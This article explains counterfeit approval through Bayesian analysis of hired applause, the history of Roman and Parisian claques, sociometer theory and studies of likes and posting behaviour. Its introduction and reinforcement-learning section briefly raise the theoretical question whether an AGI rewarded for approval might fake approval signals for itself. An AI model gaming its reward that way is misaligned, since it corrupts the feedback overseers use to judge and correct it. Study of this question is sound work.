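# Counterfeit approval: like counts, hired applause, chatbot flattery and whether an AGI could fake its own

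## What makes an approval signal genuine or counterfeit

Counterfeit approval is applause, praise or any other sign of favour produced without the favourable opinion it normally indicates. Theatres have hired people to clap, online sellers supply followers and likes in bulk, and chatbots compliment their users. Psychologists study why people care so much about what others think of them, and what happens when the signs are false. Artificial intelligence researchers ask whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine able to learn and do roughly whatever a person can, might give itself the signs of approval if its designers rewarded it for winning approval. The evidence about humans comes largely from experiments, and researchers dispute some of it. The work on AGI is only theoretical, and much of it is by one researcher, Steven Byrnes.

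### Esteem and its signs

Esteem here means a favourable opinion that one mind actually holds of another. Nobody can observe it directly, so a singer has to infer what the audience thinks from their clapping and their faces. An approval signal is any observable cue, such as applause, a like or a compliment, from which the recipient or an onlooker infers esteem. An onlooker is a third party who sees the signal and judges the recipient by it.

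People make these inferences constantly and from very little evidence, which leaves them open to false evidence. Leary and Gabriel (2022) argue in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging* that human beings differ from other social animals mainly in how much they think about whether others value and accept them. In the experiments they review, an averted gaze, an awkward pause in conversation or a research assistant's apparent forgetfulness was enough to make people feel rejected.

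An approval signal is counterfeit when somebody produces it without the esteem it normally indicates. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, so polite clapping after a dull recital counts. A hired clapper who happens to love the play is a harder case. The esteem is real, but the clapping is no evidence of it, because the clapper would have clapped anyway. A crowd may also sincerely admire a man for a rescue he never carried out. Their applause is genuine, even though he did nothing to earn it. Whether the recipient deserves the approval is therefore a separate question, which becomes important in the discussion of Adam Smith below.

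### What faking does to the information

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the damage a number. Suppose an audience applauds 90% of the performances it liked and 10% of those it did not. A critic in the lobby, who can hear the house but not see it, starts out thinking it equally likely that the audience liked the play or did not. Then the applause begins:

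P(liked | applause) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

Now the manager hires clappers, who raise the rate of applause for disliked performances from 10% to 80%:

P(liked | applause) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Counting gives the same result. Suppose the audience likes 100 of 200 performances. Without hired clappers, 90 of the liked performances and 10 of the others get applause, so 90% of the applauded performances are ones the audience liked. With hired clappers, 90 of the liked performances and 80 of the others get applause, so the share falls to 90 out of 170, or about 53%.

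| | Honest house | House with hired clappers |
|---|---|---|
| Applause when the audience liked it | 90% | 90% |
| Applause when it did not | 10% | 80% |
| Chance it liked the play, given applause | 90% | 53% |
| Chance it liked the play, given silence | 10% | 33% |

The strength of applause as evidence depends on the ratio between the two applause rates. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio, which is 9 to 1 in the honest house and only 9 to 8 in the one with clappers. If the clappers raised the rate for disliked performances to 90% as well, the ratio would be 1 and applause would give no information. A sceptical critic who gave the play one chance in five beforehand would raise that to 69% on hearing honest applause, but only to 22% on hearing the mixed kind. Silence also becomes weaker evidence, as the last row of the table shows. Hearing whether the house applauds gives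 about 0.53 bits of information without the clappers and about 0.014 with them, where one bit is enough to settle an even yes-or-no question.

These figures apply to a critic who knows about the clappers. A critic who doesn't will still put the probability at 90% when it should be 53%, and the manager profits from that error. Once word gets round, critics correct their estimates, and this hurts companies whose audiences really were delighted, because their applause no longer persuades anyone.

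### Cues that resist faking, and cues that become targets

Some cues are more reliable than applause. According to the theory of costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed separately in the 1970s, a cue is reliable when giving it is a greater burden for those who lack the quality it indicates than for those who have it. Suppose a second ticket to the play costs 40 dollars. Somebody who loved the play values another evening there at 35 dollars, so going again costs them 5 on balance. Somebody who was bored gets nothing from it and loses the full 40. If the playwright's gratitude is worth 20 dollars to each of them, the admirer returns and the bored spectator stays at home, so the playwright can tell from attendance who liked the play. This works because their net costs differ. If both lost 40 dollars, neither would return, and if both lost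 5, both would.

A like takes a moment's effort whether or not the person admires the post, so it doesn't show who admires it. Approval that takes more effort, such as returning to a show for a second night, is harder to fake, but a manager willing to pay 50 dollars a head can still fill the house with bored people on both nights.

Whether a fake cue works also depends on how watchful the person reading it is. Leary and Gabriel describe experiments in which people who had just been rejected became better at telling real smiles from fake ones, and made better use of the difference when choosing whom to work with. Whether a false smile passes may therefore depend on who sees it and whether they have recently been rejected.

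Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Applause tracks liking fairly well as long as nobody has much reason to produce it for its own sake. When a theatre starts renewing contracts according to the volume of applause, everyone whose income depends on it looks for ways to raise the volume, and the easiest way may have little to do with the performance. They can hire clappers, or a singer can close with a tune the audience always claps or ask for a hand. The last two methods involve no paid clapping, but they still weaken the link between applause and esteem, because disliked performances are now applauded more often, so the 10% in the example rises. Approval signals are especially prone to this because people want them both for what they indicate and for the benefits they bring.

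### Who is fooled

Counterfeits work on people in three different ways, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

*The recipient is fooled.* The manager hires clappers without telling the singer, who believes the audience loved her. Her pleasure rests on this false belief and would presumably shrink if she learned the truth.

*Only onlookers are fooled.* The singer hires the clappers herself. She learns nothing from the applause, but the critics and the next theatre's manager don't know it was hired, so she gains the reviews and the engagement. She need not enjoy the applause. Leary and Gabriel make a similar distinction when they describe a business person who joins an association for the sales contacts, without caring about being accepted by its members.

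*The recipient knows and responds anyway.* The singer knows the audience would have clapped whatever she did, because she paid them to, but she still feels warmed by the applause. Her estimate of what they think has not changed, so something else must cause the feeling. This case is the hardest of the three to explain, and whether it happens at all depends on what people want when they want approval.

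### Smith on praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), held that people want two things that are easy to confuse: praise, and praiseworthiness, which means being a fit object of praise whether or not any arrives. A human being desires "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning deserving of love. Smith thought that nature had to supply both desires, because the desire for approval alone would have made people wish only to seem fit for society, leading them to fake virtue and hide vice. The desire to merit approval was needed to make them want to be fit for it.

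Smith therefore thinks that even the most sincere praise gives a sound mind little pleasure unless it can be taken as some proof of merit. If people applaud a man for something he did not do, he should feel that they are applauding someone else. Similarly, compliments on the complexion of a woman who wears make-up ought to remind her of what people would say of her real one. Smith considers it a mark of levity and weakness to enjoy such "groundless applause". He calls this vanity, and traces affectation and common lying to it.

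Smith's groundless applause differs from a counterfeit signal because, in most of his examples, the admirers are sincere but mistaken about the facts. But his argument applies even more strongly to hired clapping, which isn't evidence of merit or of anyone's opinion.

Smith also explained how vain people enjoy admiration they know they haven't earned. A liar who entertains company with invented adventures imagines himself in his listeners' place and admires himself as they do, without judging himself by what he knows. A conscientious person also enjoys imagined approval, but he imagines how others would regard him if they knew the facts, and this comforts him even when no one praises him.

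Smith left it somewhat unsettled how common this weakness is. He wrote that only the most superficial people can take much delight in praise they know to be unmerited, but earlier in the same chapter he wrote that experience teaches us how common affectation and lying are. He had no experiments to go on, and "weak" and "wise" are partly terms of judgement. His distinction has lasted better than his estimate of how common the weakness is. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, begin from the same passage to separate reputation-seeking from a felt obligation to do as others expect, with no reward in view. They differ from Smith on the source of the obligation, which in their model does not depend on merit. The model, which remains a hypothesis, is that people conform because doing so makes the behaviour of those around them easier to predict, and the brain uses more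 energy in unpredictable surroundings.

### Self-esteem as a gauge

The psychologist Mark Leary gives a second account of what people want in *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999). His sociometer theory treats self-esteem, a person's feeling about their own worth, as the reading on a gauge of social acceptance. According to the theory, early humans who lost their place in a group tended to die or leave no children, so people evolved a mechanism that monitors cues of acceptance and rejection. When the cues suggest that others value a relationship less than before, self-esteem drops, which alerts the person to the problem and prompts them to try to repair it. Leary and Baumeister (2000) develop the theory at length in *The Nature and Function of Self-Esteem*.

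*An Evolutionary-Psychological Interpretation of Self-Esteem* (Glenn, 1998) retells an analogy from Leary's earlier work. A visitor from another planet notices that whenever the needle on a car's fuel gauge nears "empty", the driver does something that sends it back to "full". The visitor concludes that drivers want the needle to point to "full", when they actually want fuel. In Leary's view, psychologists made the same mistake when they supposed that people have a basic need for self-esteem.

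The experiments behind the theory themselves used counterfeit signals. In one that Glenn describes, participants introduced themselves to a stranger over an intercom, then received a fake verdict of acceptance or rejection, presented as the stranger's. In another, participants were told that they would work in a group or alone, and that either chance or the others' preferences had decided this. Those who believed the others had rejected them rated themselves lower than those who believed chance had left them out. So the gauge, if it is one, responds to the reason behind a cue, and being alone is not enough to lower it. Apparent acceptance did not raise people's ratings of themselves in either experiment.

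That last result is in dispute. Leary and Gabriel report a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found almost the reverse. Acceptance raised self-esteem above the level of neutral control groups, while rejection did not reliably lower it. They answer that people tend to take neutral feedback as rejection, which would distort the comparison, and that people who have been hurt may hide it on a questionnaire. Neither reply settles how much false approval can raise self-esteem. *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, which compares the sociometer with a rival theory that ties self-regard to status, finds good evidence that self-esteem tracks acceptance but only mixed evidence that it steers behaviour. It also notes that rejection lowers self-esteem even when it is imaginary or comes from an impersonal source, which fits poorly with a gauge that responds only to what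 other minds think. Glenn doubted that there is a single gauge and argued for several, such as one for potential mates and another for allies. If so, a crowd's applause might affect one gauge but not the others.

In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Leary compares tricking the gauge by raising self-esteem directly to altering the figures on a bank statement, which does not pay the bills. Someone whose self-esteem is high even though nobody values them has no friends to call on, and has also lost the warning that would have prompted them to look for some.

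Attempts to raise self-esteem give this some support. In 1986 California agreed to fund a self-esteem task force, whose champion hoped that higher self-esteem would reduce crime, teenage pregnancy and school failure. Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues (2003) reviewed the research in *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?* and found no evidence that boosting self-esteem through therapy or school programmes brings benefits. They warned that indiscriminate praise might just as easily promote narcissism, and recommended praise as a reward for good conduct and improvement, which would tie it to what a person has actually done.

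But the same review complicates the comparison with a bank statement. It accepts that high self-esteem makes people happier, while admitting that research had not clearly established this. In 1999 Leary himself accepted that some self-esteem programmes help people, which he attributed to an increase in "real or perceived social acceptance". If perceived acceptance is enough, counterfeit approval could help its recipient for as long as it went undetected. Leary and Gabriel list many things that make people feel more valued without changing any of their relationships, such as religion, absorbing stories and one-sided attachments to celebrities, and conclude that these can satisfy the need at least for a time. Sociometer theory thus easily explains why someone fooled by counterfeit approval feels better. It less easily explains why someone who knows the approval is fake would feel better too,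 unless the gauge responds to some cues regardless of what the person believes.

### Reward and reinforcement learning

AI researchers describe wants of this kind using terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by scoring the results of its actions. The score is called the reward, and the system changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward function is the part of the system that calculates the reward from what happens, so it shapes what the system learns to pursue. In a chess program, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

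Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies the same scheme to people. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets the reward signals for that learning. He proposes that one of these rewards is Approval Reward, a human drive that rewards us when someone who matters to us seems to feel good about us and punishes us when they seem to feel bad about us. The word "seem" matters because a reward function has no direct access to another mind, so the reward depends on a guess, based on cues, about what the other person feels.

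## Hired applause in the theatre

A claque is an organised group of people who applaud on a leader's orders, usually in return for money or a cheap seat. The word comes from the French *claquer*, to clap, and Parisians turned the practice into a trade in the nineteenth century. Romans had hired and drilled applauders about 1,800 years earlier.

### Nero's applauders and the Roman law courts

When the emperor Nero sang in public at Naples, visitors from Alexandria applauded in rhythm, and he liked it enough to send for more of them. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Nero* that Nero then picked some young knights, members of the order below the senators, and more than 5,000 strong young commoners to learn the Alexandrian styles of applause, which they called "the bees", "the roof-tiles" and "the bricks", probably after the sounds. They applauded in groups whenever Nero sang, and each group's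 leader received 400,000 sesterces.

In *The Annals*, Tacitus describes a corps of knights called the Augustani, who applauded day and night and gave Nero's voice the titles of gods. Some joined out of frivolity and others because they hoped for promotion. Burrus, a senior adviser to Nero, was also there, and he "grieved and yet applauded". Nobody had hired him to clap, but his applause was as counterfeit as theirs because he was appalled by what he saw.

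It is hard to say whom this applause fooled. Nero had recruited the applauders himself, and the rest of the audience could pick them out by their thick hair and fine clothes. Both historians wrote decades after Nero's death and disliked him, so their details deserve some caution, but neither excerpt suggests that Nero tried hard to hide the arrangement.

By about the year 100, ordinary lawyers were also hiring applause, though they spent less on it. Pliny the Younger, who pleaded in Rome's civil courts, complained in a letter that speakers' agents openly handed out money to the audience in the middle of the courthouse. The day before, two of his own attendants had gone to applaud for three denarii each, roughly what a legionary earned in three or four days. Many of the hired audience did not listen to the speeches, so someone had to signal when to cheer. Pliny told passers-by that they could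 pick out the worst speaker without stopping to listen, because he would be getting the most applause.

He was being sarcastic, but the rule is sound if bad speakers hire so many more clappers than good speakers do that bad speeches get applause more often than good ones. Applause is then evidence that a speech is bad.

### Who paid whom in Paris

French playwrights had long given tickets to poor people who would shout for a play or hiss it. *Les Comédiens-Français et leurs publics* (Yvernault, 2023) dates the organised claque to 1782, when the Comédie-Française, the national theatre company, moved into a new building. The pit now had seats and higher prices, and its audience was quieter than the old standing crowd, so the company needed someone to liven it up. According to *Nothing New About Paid-For Applause* (Thompson, 1920), most authorities date the claque as an institution to 1820,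 when Sauton and Porcher opened a Paris agency called L'Assurance des Succès Dramatiques ("insurance of dramatic success"). By 1830 a theatre manager could order any number of claqueurs, with a leader to direct them.

Claque leaders also paid theatre managers. In *Les soirées de l'orchestre* (1852), a book of satirical tales and essays, the composer Hector Berlioz has a would-be claque leader offer a manager 20,000 francs down and 10,000 a year for the job. The manager holds out for 30,000 down and demands 100 men on ordinary nights and at least 500 at premieres and important debuts. One of Berlioz's listeners interrupts in surprise, having always supposed that the manager paid the leader.

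The leader could earn his money back from his recruits and from the singers. He recruited hairdressers' boys, travelling salesmen, poor students and other people who loved the theatre, and most of them paid him 30 or 40 sous (1.5 or 2 francs) for their tickets. He had to pay men only at big premieres when he ran short of volunteers, and they got up to three francs and a glass of brandy. The singers brought in much more. One would slip him 500 francs for special treatment, the senior singer in the same line of roles would hear of it and give 1,000, and so on through the cast. Even if the leader paid all 500 men three francs each, those two singers would cover the 1,500 francs.

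Berlioz was joking, and his sums are only illustrative, but the evidence that leaders bought their posts is firmer. *A Brief History of the Claque* (1964) records that the man who wrote a claqueur's memoirs, published in 1829, paid 6,000 francs to become leader at the Opéra, the city's main opera house. Yvernault notes that at about the same time a man named Vacher bought the equivalent post at the Comédie-Française from two predecessors. Prices for single reactions are much less certain. Flame Tree Pro's *The Claque* lists five francs for ordinary applause, 12.5 for groans and 15 for renewed applause, but gives no source. Five francs for one burst of clapping would also be more than Berlioz's leader pays a man for the whole evening.

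### From rehearsal to ovation

The best-known leader was Auguste Levasseur, known as Auguste, who ran the claque at the Opéra in the 1830s under its director, Louis Véron. According to Opera Holland Park, a London opera company, Levasseur studied the libretto and score, attended rehearsals with the management's approval and sometimes suggested improvements to new works. He then gave Véron a plan of applause for the evening, according to *Putting the Claque in its Proper Perspective* (2012), which summarises the historian William Crosten's account of the period.

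Berlioz, who knew Levasseur from his own evenings in the pit, shows him bargaining over such plans. A composer would ask for three rounds of applause in one place and shouts of "bis" ("again") in another. Levasseur might agree, say it was dangerous, or tell the composer to have a few friends start clapping so he could follow if it caught on. He turned down requests he thought would get his men hissed. Before the most important premieres, he brought in the claque leaders from two other theatres with their men and drilled everyone in the empty pit, libretto in hand.

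During performances, most of the claqueurs sat together in the middle of the pit under the great chandelier, so Parisians nicknamed them "knights of the chandelier". They also called them "Romans", after Nero's men. Lan's *Mémoires d'un chef de claque* (1883) also begins its story of the profession with Nero's men. Levasseur placed other men around the house so that the shouting would seem spontaneous. Berlioz once happened to sit in the middle of the front line, and Levasseur politely moved him because he was splitting it in two.

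Thompson lists the separate jobs claqueurs had. The *rieur* laughed infectiously at the jokes. The *pleureuse*, usually a woman, wept through the sad scenes into handkerchiefs, some soaked in a lotion that brought on tears and annoyed the people in the next seats. The *bisseur* called for encores. The "tickler" kept his neighbours cheerful with sweets and spicy stories, while the *commissaire* learned the work by heart and pointed out its best parts to people nearby. Berlioz adds claqueurs who dressed as retired colonels and tapped the floor approvingly with a cane. Their disguises made one hired group look like unconnected people who had each decided to approve.

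The leader directed all this with signals. In Berlioz's account, Levasseur made a "brrr" noise to call for fast clapping and stamping, and moved his head from side to side with a smile to ask for moderate laughter. The claque could also hide a singer's bad note by starting to applaud just before it. When the actress Rachel complained that a second performance had gone less well than the first, a claque leader replied in a letter, which Thompson quotes. He wrote that on the first night he had led the attack in person 33 times, with results that included four "hilarities" and two "indefinite explosions". His men had then told him they were too exhausted to repeat this, so he had studied the manuscript and made some cuts for their sake on the second night.

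Hired clappers mainly clapped first and hoped others would join in, but there was also a more devious method. If the public had grown bored with a singer, someone could plant a man in a dark corner to hiss her just after she had sung especially well, so that the indignant audience would rise to defend her. Berlioz says few singers would agree to this, even though they knew the hiss was false.

Hired applause could also provoke the audience. Berlioz describes an influential but bad singer who was angry at the claque's silence and got the manager to order applause for the next act. Three hundred men clapped while she sang even more out of tune, and the public responded with whistles. Throwing flowers could backfire too. The Opéra once gave the job to four young dancers, who always sat in the same places and threw the same bouquets to the same singer at the same moment, until the audience began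 to laugh at them.

### Who was fooled

The manager knew the applause was hired, because he had sold the leader his post or ordered the men, and he could use them against his own performers. Berlioz says he heard Levasseur walk along the rows before the curtain went up, repeating "Nothing for Monsieur Dérivis", and that Dérivis, a bass, got no applause all evening. After two or three such nights, a manager could tell a singer he wanted to dismiss that the public did not care for him. A singer who believed this mistook the silence of the hired men for the opinion of the public. The trick sometimes failed with a first-rate artist, because the rest of the house noticed the silence, guessed the reason and applauded harder.

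Performers who paid for applause knew where it came from, and Rachel clearly did too. They may have wanted it to influence others, since a visible success could lead a theatre to renew a contract. Berlioz thought they also enjoyed it. He wrote that some artists deceive themselves about the value of this approval, while others have no illusions and want it anyway. He joked that they would be happy with the applause of a troupe of dummies, or of a clapping machine whose handle they turned themselves. He thought habit, imagination and a little weakness of mind made the sound itself pleasant, whatever it meant. This is a satirist's guess about his colleagues, but it describes people who respond to a signal they know is fake.

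Critics could learn little from the audience's reaction. Berlioz claims that at premieres at the Opéra-Comique, another Paris theatre, everyone in the audience except the critics was a claqueur, and that most of the critics were themselves more or less in the pay of success.

The paying public is the hardest group to judge. Parisians knew that claques existed, and Victor Hugo joked in *Les Misérables* about the select claque at the Opéra. Berlioz says that people enjoyed watching the claque work. But a spectator who knew that some of the applause was hired could still mistake a particular shout from the gallery for a real one, and Levasseur scattered men around the house to encourage that mistake.

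### Steady nerves or blackmail

Defenders of the claque said that performers needed it. When Arsène Houssaye took over the Comédie-Française in the middle of the century and considered abolishing the claque, Vacher told him that it kept up the spirits of authors and actors, and that even the veteran Samson could not act in icy silence. Houssaye objected that Molière had managed without one. Vacher replied that Molière had had a proper pit, full of people who knew when to applaud. He also insisted that he was fair and clapped only when everybody ought to. Yvernault takes the conversation from Houssaye's memoirs, and the wording may be Houssaye's, since he evidently enjoyed telling the story. But the argument is consistent with her account that the claque began in a theatre whose audience had gone quiet.

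Véron gave a more high-minded defence in his memoirs, where he recalled telling Levasseur to end quarrels in the audience, protect the weak against the strong and stop unfair campaigns against artists. Crosten accepted that Véron wanted this but thought his motive was profit, because feuds between rival factions kept respectable customers away. Under either explanation, the applause could still be dishonest. A claque that drowns out organised hecklers may even give the public a more accurate impression than it would get without the claque.

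An anonymous observer at the Comédie-Française, whose notes Yvernault cites, wrote that only the claqueurs had applauded a performance of *Tartuffe* in August 1825. Twelve days later he thought they had nearly harmed a promising young actress, Mademoiselle Bourbier, while trying to help her. In 1849 the playwright Émile Segaud published a pamphlet, *À bas la claque!* ("Down with the claque!"), arguing that the claque had made the public passive. He wrote that real spectators now left the applauding to the professionals and had stopped hissing too, so Paris no longer had clear successes or failures.

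If Segaud was right, the claque added false applause and also discouraged the genuine kind. In the example of the critic in the lobby, the audience still clapped 90% of the performances it liked. That figure falls once genuine admirers stop clapping, and applause becomes even less informative because good performances get less of it while bad ones get more. Berlioz thought the claque had also spoiled the music. He blamed it for the showy closing sections of Italian arias, for the bass drum and for choruses in unison, all of which composers used to set off applause. This is an example of Goodhart's law, though Berlioz was not a neutral judge of Italian opera.

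The most serious charge against claques was extortion. In the 1820s, Paris claque leaders demanded some of a playwright's free tickets before a premiere, resold the ones they did not need and also took cash from the performers. Anyone who refused could expect a silent audience. Thompson reports that the Italian claques worked in secret and were closer to blackmail, since American singers who began their careers in Italy said claque leaders promised an ovation to those who paid and hissing to those who did not.

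### Why claques declined

The sources are clearer about who opposed claques than about why claques disappeared. In 1898 Jules Claretie, who then ran the Comédie-Française, noted that several of its actors were asking for the claque to be abolished as a matter of artistic dignity. He himself worried about members who cultivated friendly journalists and put their own interests above the company's. Any actor could pay the claque in order to outshine the others, and this caused quarrels within the troupe.

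Audiences' habits also changed. The conductors Gustav Mahler and Arturo Toscanini discouraged claques as part of a wider movement towards quiet, attentive listening, and a claque has far fewer chances to clap when the audience stays silent until the end of an act. Claques probably also declined because hired applause lost value as people learned to discount it. When a scandal exposed the claque at the Chicago opera around 1920, Thompson judged that claques there and in New York had never made or broken a career, and that Americans were offended because the theatres tolerated them.

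The decline was slow and incomplete. In February 1962 the Metropolitan Opera in New York complained, in a notice handed to its audience, of noisy demonstrations led by a paid claque, and threatened to abolish standing room unless they were curbed. Organised clappers still worked at the Bolshoi Theatre in Moscow in 2013. By then broadcasters had long been able to use recorded laughter.

### Whether applause spreads

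People who paid for a claque assumed that applause spreads from those who start it to the rest of the house. Mann, Faria and colleagues measured this spread in *The dynamics of audience applause* (2013). They filmed 107 students at the University of Leeds, in six groups of 13 to 20, as each group watched two seven-minute talks on biology. They asked the students to record the speaker's body language so that they wouldn't think about their own clapping, and told them to applaud at the end because the speakers were volunteers.

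The first clap came on average 2.1 seconds after a talk ended, and the last person joined in 2.9 seconds later. The whole round lasted about six seconds. All but three of the students clapped.

The researchers then compared several models of what makes a person start. People might begin independently of one another, copy their immediate neighbours, react only to the first clap, or hold back until clapping passes a tipping point. The model that fitted best was simpler than most of these. A silent person's rate of starting rises in proportion to the share of the audience already clapping, wherever those people sit:

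rate of starting = 2.15 per second × share of the audience already clapping

When one person is clapping in a room of 20, each listener's rate of joining is about 0.11 per second, so a given listener would take about nine seconds on average to join if nobody else did. With ten people clapping, the rate is about 1.08 per second and the average wait is less than one second. But because 19 people hear the first person clapping, one of them will typically join within about half a second, which makes the others likely to join sooner.

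On this model a single clapper is enough to set off the whole room, so a claque would be useful mostly for getting the room clapping sooner. If the same rate held in a theatre of 2,000 people, which nobody has tested, half the house would be clapping after ln((1 − p)/p) / 2.15 seconds, where p is the share that starts at once. That is about 3.5 seconds with one enthusiast, about 1.4 with Berlioz's 100 men and about half a second with his 500. Saving two or three seconds could matter after an aria, when the orchestra may be about to go on, but would hardly matter at the final curtain.

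However, the study cannot show that hired clappers work. There were none in the room, and the researchers had told everyone to applaud, so the students only had to decide when. A claque's job is harder when the audience doesn't want to clap at all, and Berlioz's whistling crowd suggests that people may then react against the applause. Neighbours probably made no difference in Leeds because everyone in the small seminar room could hear everyone else, which might not be true in an opera house. Mann and colleagues also didn't ask the students what they thought of the talks, so the results don't show whether people who join in come to like the performance more.

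The chance that a person stopped after each clap also depended mainly on how many others had already stopped, and only slightly on how long that person had been clapping. When half the audience had finished, those still clapping had roughly a one-in-three chance of stopping after each clap. Because people wait for others to stop, the length of the applause is partly luck. Mann and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times with identical settings. Most rounds of applause came to between 9 and 15 claps per person, but a few went beyond 30. An audience can therefore applaud one speaker much longer than another without having liked the talk any better, even without hired clappers.

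## Do likes act as rewards? Posting records and brain scans

Social media platforms count every like and record the time of every post, so researchers can check whether approval changes what people do next. If likes act as rewards in the reinforcement-learning sense, people who get more of them should post again sooner, whether or not they enjoy getting them.

### Trading effort against lost time

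Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, using a theory that neuroscientists had developed to explain how fast a rat presses a lever for food. One of the researchers recalls in *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* that getting fewer likes than expected felt very similar to a prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets. In such theories, this gap drives learning.

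According to the theory, anyone deciding how long to wait before acting again faces two costs. Acting in quick succession takes effort, and waiting means missing the rewards that could have arrived in the meantime. In the simplest version, the cost of waiting t days is

cost = a/t + R × t

where a measures how tiring it is to hurry and R is the average reward per day. The first term shrinks as the wait grows and the second one rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −a/t² + R, equals zero, which gives

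best wait = √(a/R)

Suppose that a is 8, with effort measured in likes, and that R is 2 likes a day. The best wait is two days, with a total loss of 8 (4 in effort and 4 in missed likes). Waiting one day or four days would bring the total to 10. If R quadruples to 8, the best wait halves to one day.

R is a daily rate that depends partly on how often the person posts. If every post earns r likes, the net reward per day is (r − a/t)/t, which is highest when t = 2a/r. Doubling the likes on each post therefore halves the best wait and quadruples R, so the two formulas are consistent.

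Lindström and colleagues' model includes the same two costs, but the simulated user doesn't calculate the best wait. It finds a good one by trial and error. After each post the model works out

surprise = likes received − C/wait − average reward × wait

where C is that person's sensitivity to effort. A positive surprise raises the running estimate of average reward, and a negative one lowers it. The model also compares the latest wait with the one before. If the user waited longer than last time and was disappointed, the typical wait gets shorter, and if the longer wait paid off, it gets longer. A third number, the learning rate, sets the size of these adjustments, so a user with a learning rate near zero ignores likes.

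For example, suppose a user with a learning rate of 0.05 waits two days before one post and three days before the next, and the second post falls 4 short of expectations. The logarithm of the typical wait drops by 0.05 × 1 × 4 = 0.2. The estimate of average reward also drops by 0.2, which pushes the logarithm back up by 0.01. The next wait will be about 17% shorter on average. A single disappointment can therefore make a user post sooner, but a higher average reward still leads to shorter waits.

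### A million posts and 25 minutes of memes

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers included the forums partly because fake likes and commercial motives could distort the Instagram data.

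For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate. When a user's estimated average reward was high, the wait before the next post was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter than when it was low. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter. Under the square-root rule, a 1% rise in R should shorten the wait by about 0.5%. The measured reduction was 0.34% on Instagram and between 0.18% and 0.41% on the forums, so people responded in the predicted direction but less strongly than the rule implies.

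The researchers couldn't tell from records like these whether likes caused the faster posting, so they also ran an experiment. They recruited 176 people online and gave them 25 minutes to post memes, as often as they wished, on a site that resembled a social network. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the number was random, between 0 and 9 per post in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Some people had the higher range first and others the lower. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes (p = 0.013).

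These likes were counterfeit, since they reflected nobody's opinion of the memes. They still changed behaviour, presumably because most participants thought they were real, but the effect was modest. The average post received 4.5 likes in the low-reward half and 14.5 in the high-reward half, so someone who posted only for likes and followed the formula 2a/r would have waited more than three times as long between posts in the low-reward half. The participants' pace evidently depended mostly on other things, such as how long they spent looking at other people's memes, and they had little time to learn in 25 minutes.

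### Adolescents and adults

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) applied the same model to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher than the adults', which suggests that changes in likes affected their posting more.

That percentage makes the difference sound larger than it is. Individuals varied so much that the gap between the averages was only 0.08 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52 times in 100. In simulations, the method recovered a difference between large groups but estimated individual rates poorly. The correlation between simulated users' true learning rates and the rates estimated from their posts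 was only 0.18, which is too low to tell whether a particular teenager is unusually sensitive to likes.

The adolescents also received about twice as many likes per post as the adults (208 against 97) but posted less often, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3 days. Comparing the two groups' averages would therefore misleadingly suggest that more likes go with slower posting. The learning model avoids this problem by tracking each person over time.

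In a separate experiment, 92 adolescents and 102 adults posted memes and received likes. The participants knew that the likes came from 40 people who had rated the memes in an earlier survey. Those ratings were genuine opinions, but the raters never saw the participants' posts. Everyone chose from popular memes for the first seven minutes and from unpopular ones for the next seven. When the likes dropped, the adolescents' mood fell by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and the adults' by 2.7. The two groups did not differ in how much the drop changed their posting speed.

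Everyone had the popular memes first, so boredom may account for some of the fall in mood, and the adolescents may have become bored sooner. Still, the experiment suggests that likes can affect how people feel without obviously changing how often they post.

### Habit

People who post every day may have stopped paying attention to the response. Anderson and Wood examined this possibility in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* (2023). They first reanalysed Instagram data from the same source Lindström and colleagues used. They left out 264 users who averaged more than 1,000 likes per post, since some of them might have bought likes or had professionals run their accounts. Likes sped up the next post mainly among people who posted infrequently. But this evidence was weak, because the researchers measured habit by posting frequency, and anyone who posts frequently also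 has short waits between posts.

Anderson and Wood then followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. to record which reactions had arrived before the next post. The researchers measured habit by asking participants how automatic posting felt. People with weak habits posted again sooner when their last post had received more positive reactions, while people with strong habits showed no reliable change. The difference explained less than 2% of the variation in waiting times. When the researchers used past posting frequency to measure habit instead, even the infrequent posters' response fell just short of statistical significance.

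The habitual posters didn't know this about themselves. They rated feedback as at least as important to them as other participants did, and expected to post more after getting a good response. Surveys that ask people whether they post for likes may therefore be misleading. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation that tracked 400 Twitter users for two weeks, describes the same contrast between very frequent posters, who carried on whatever response they got, and less frequent ones, who reacted to it.

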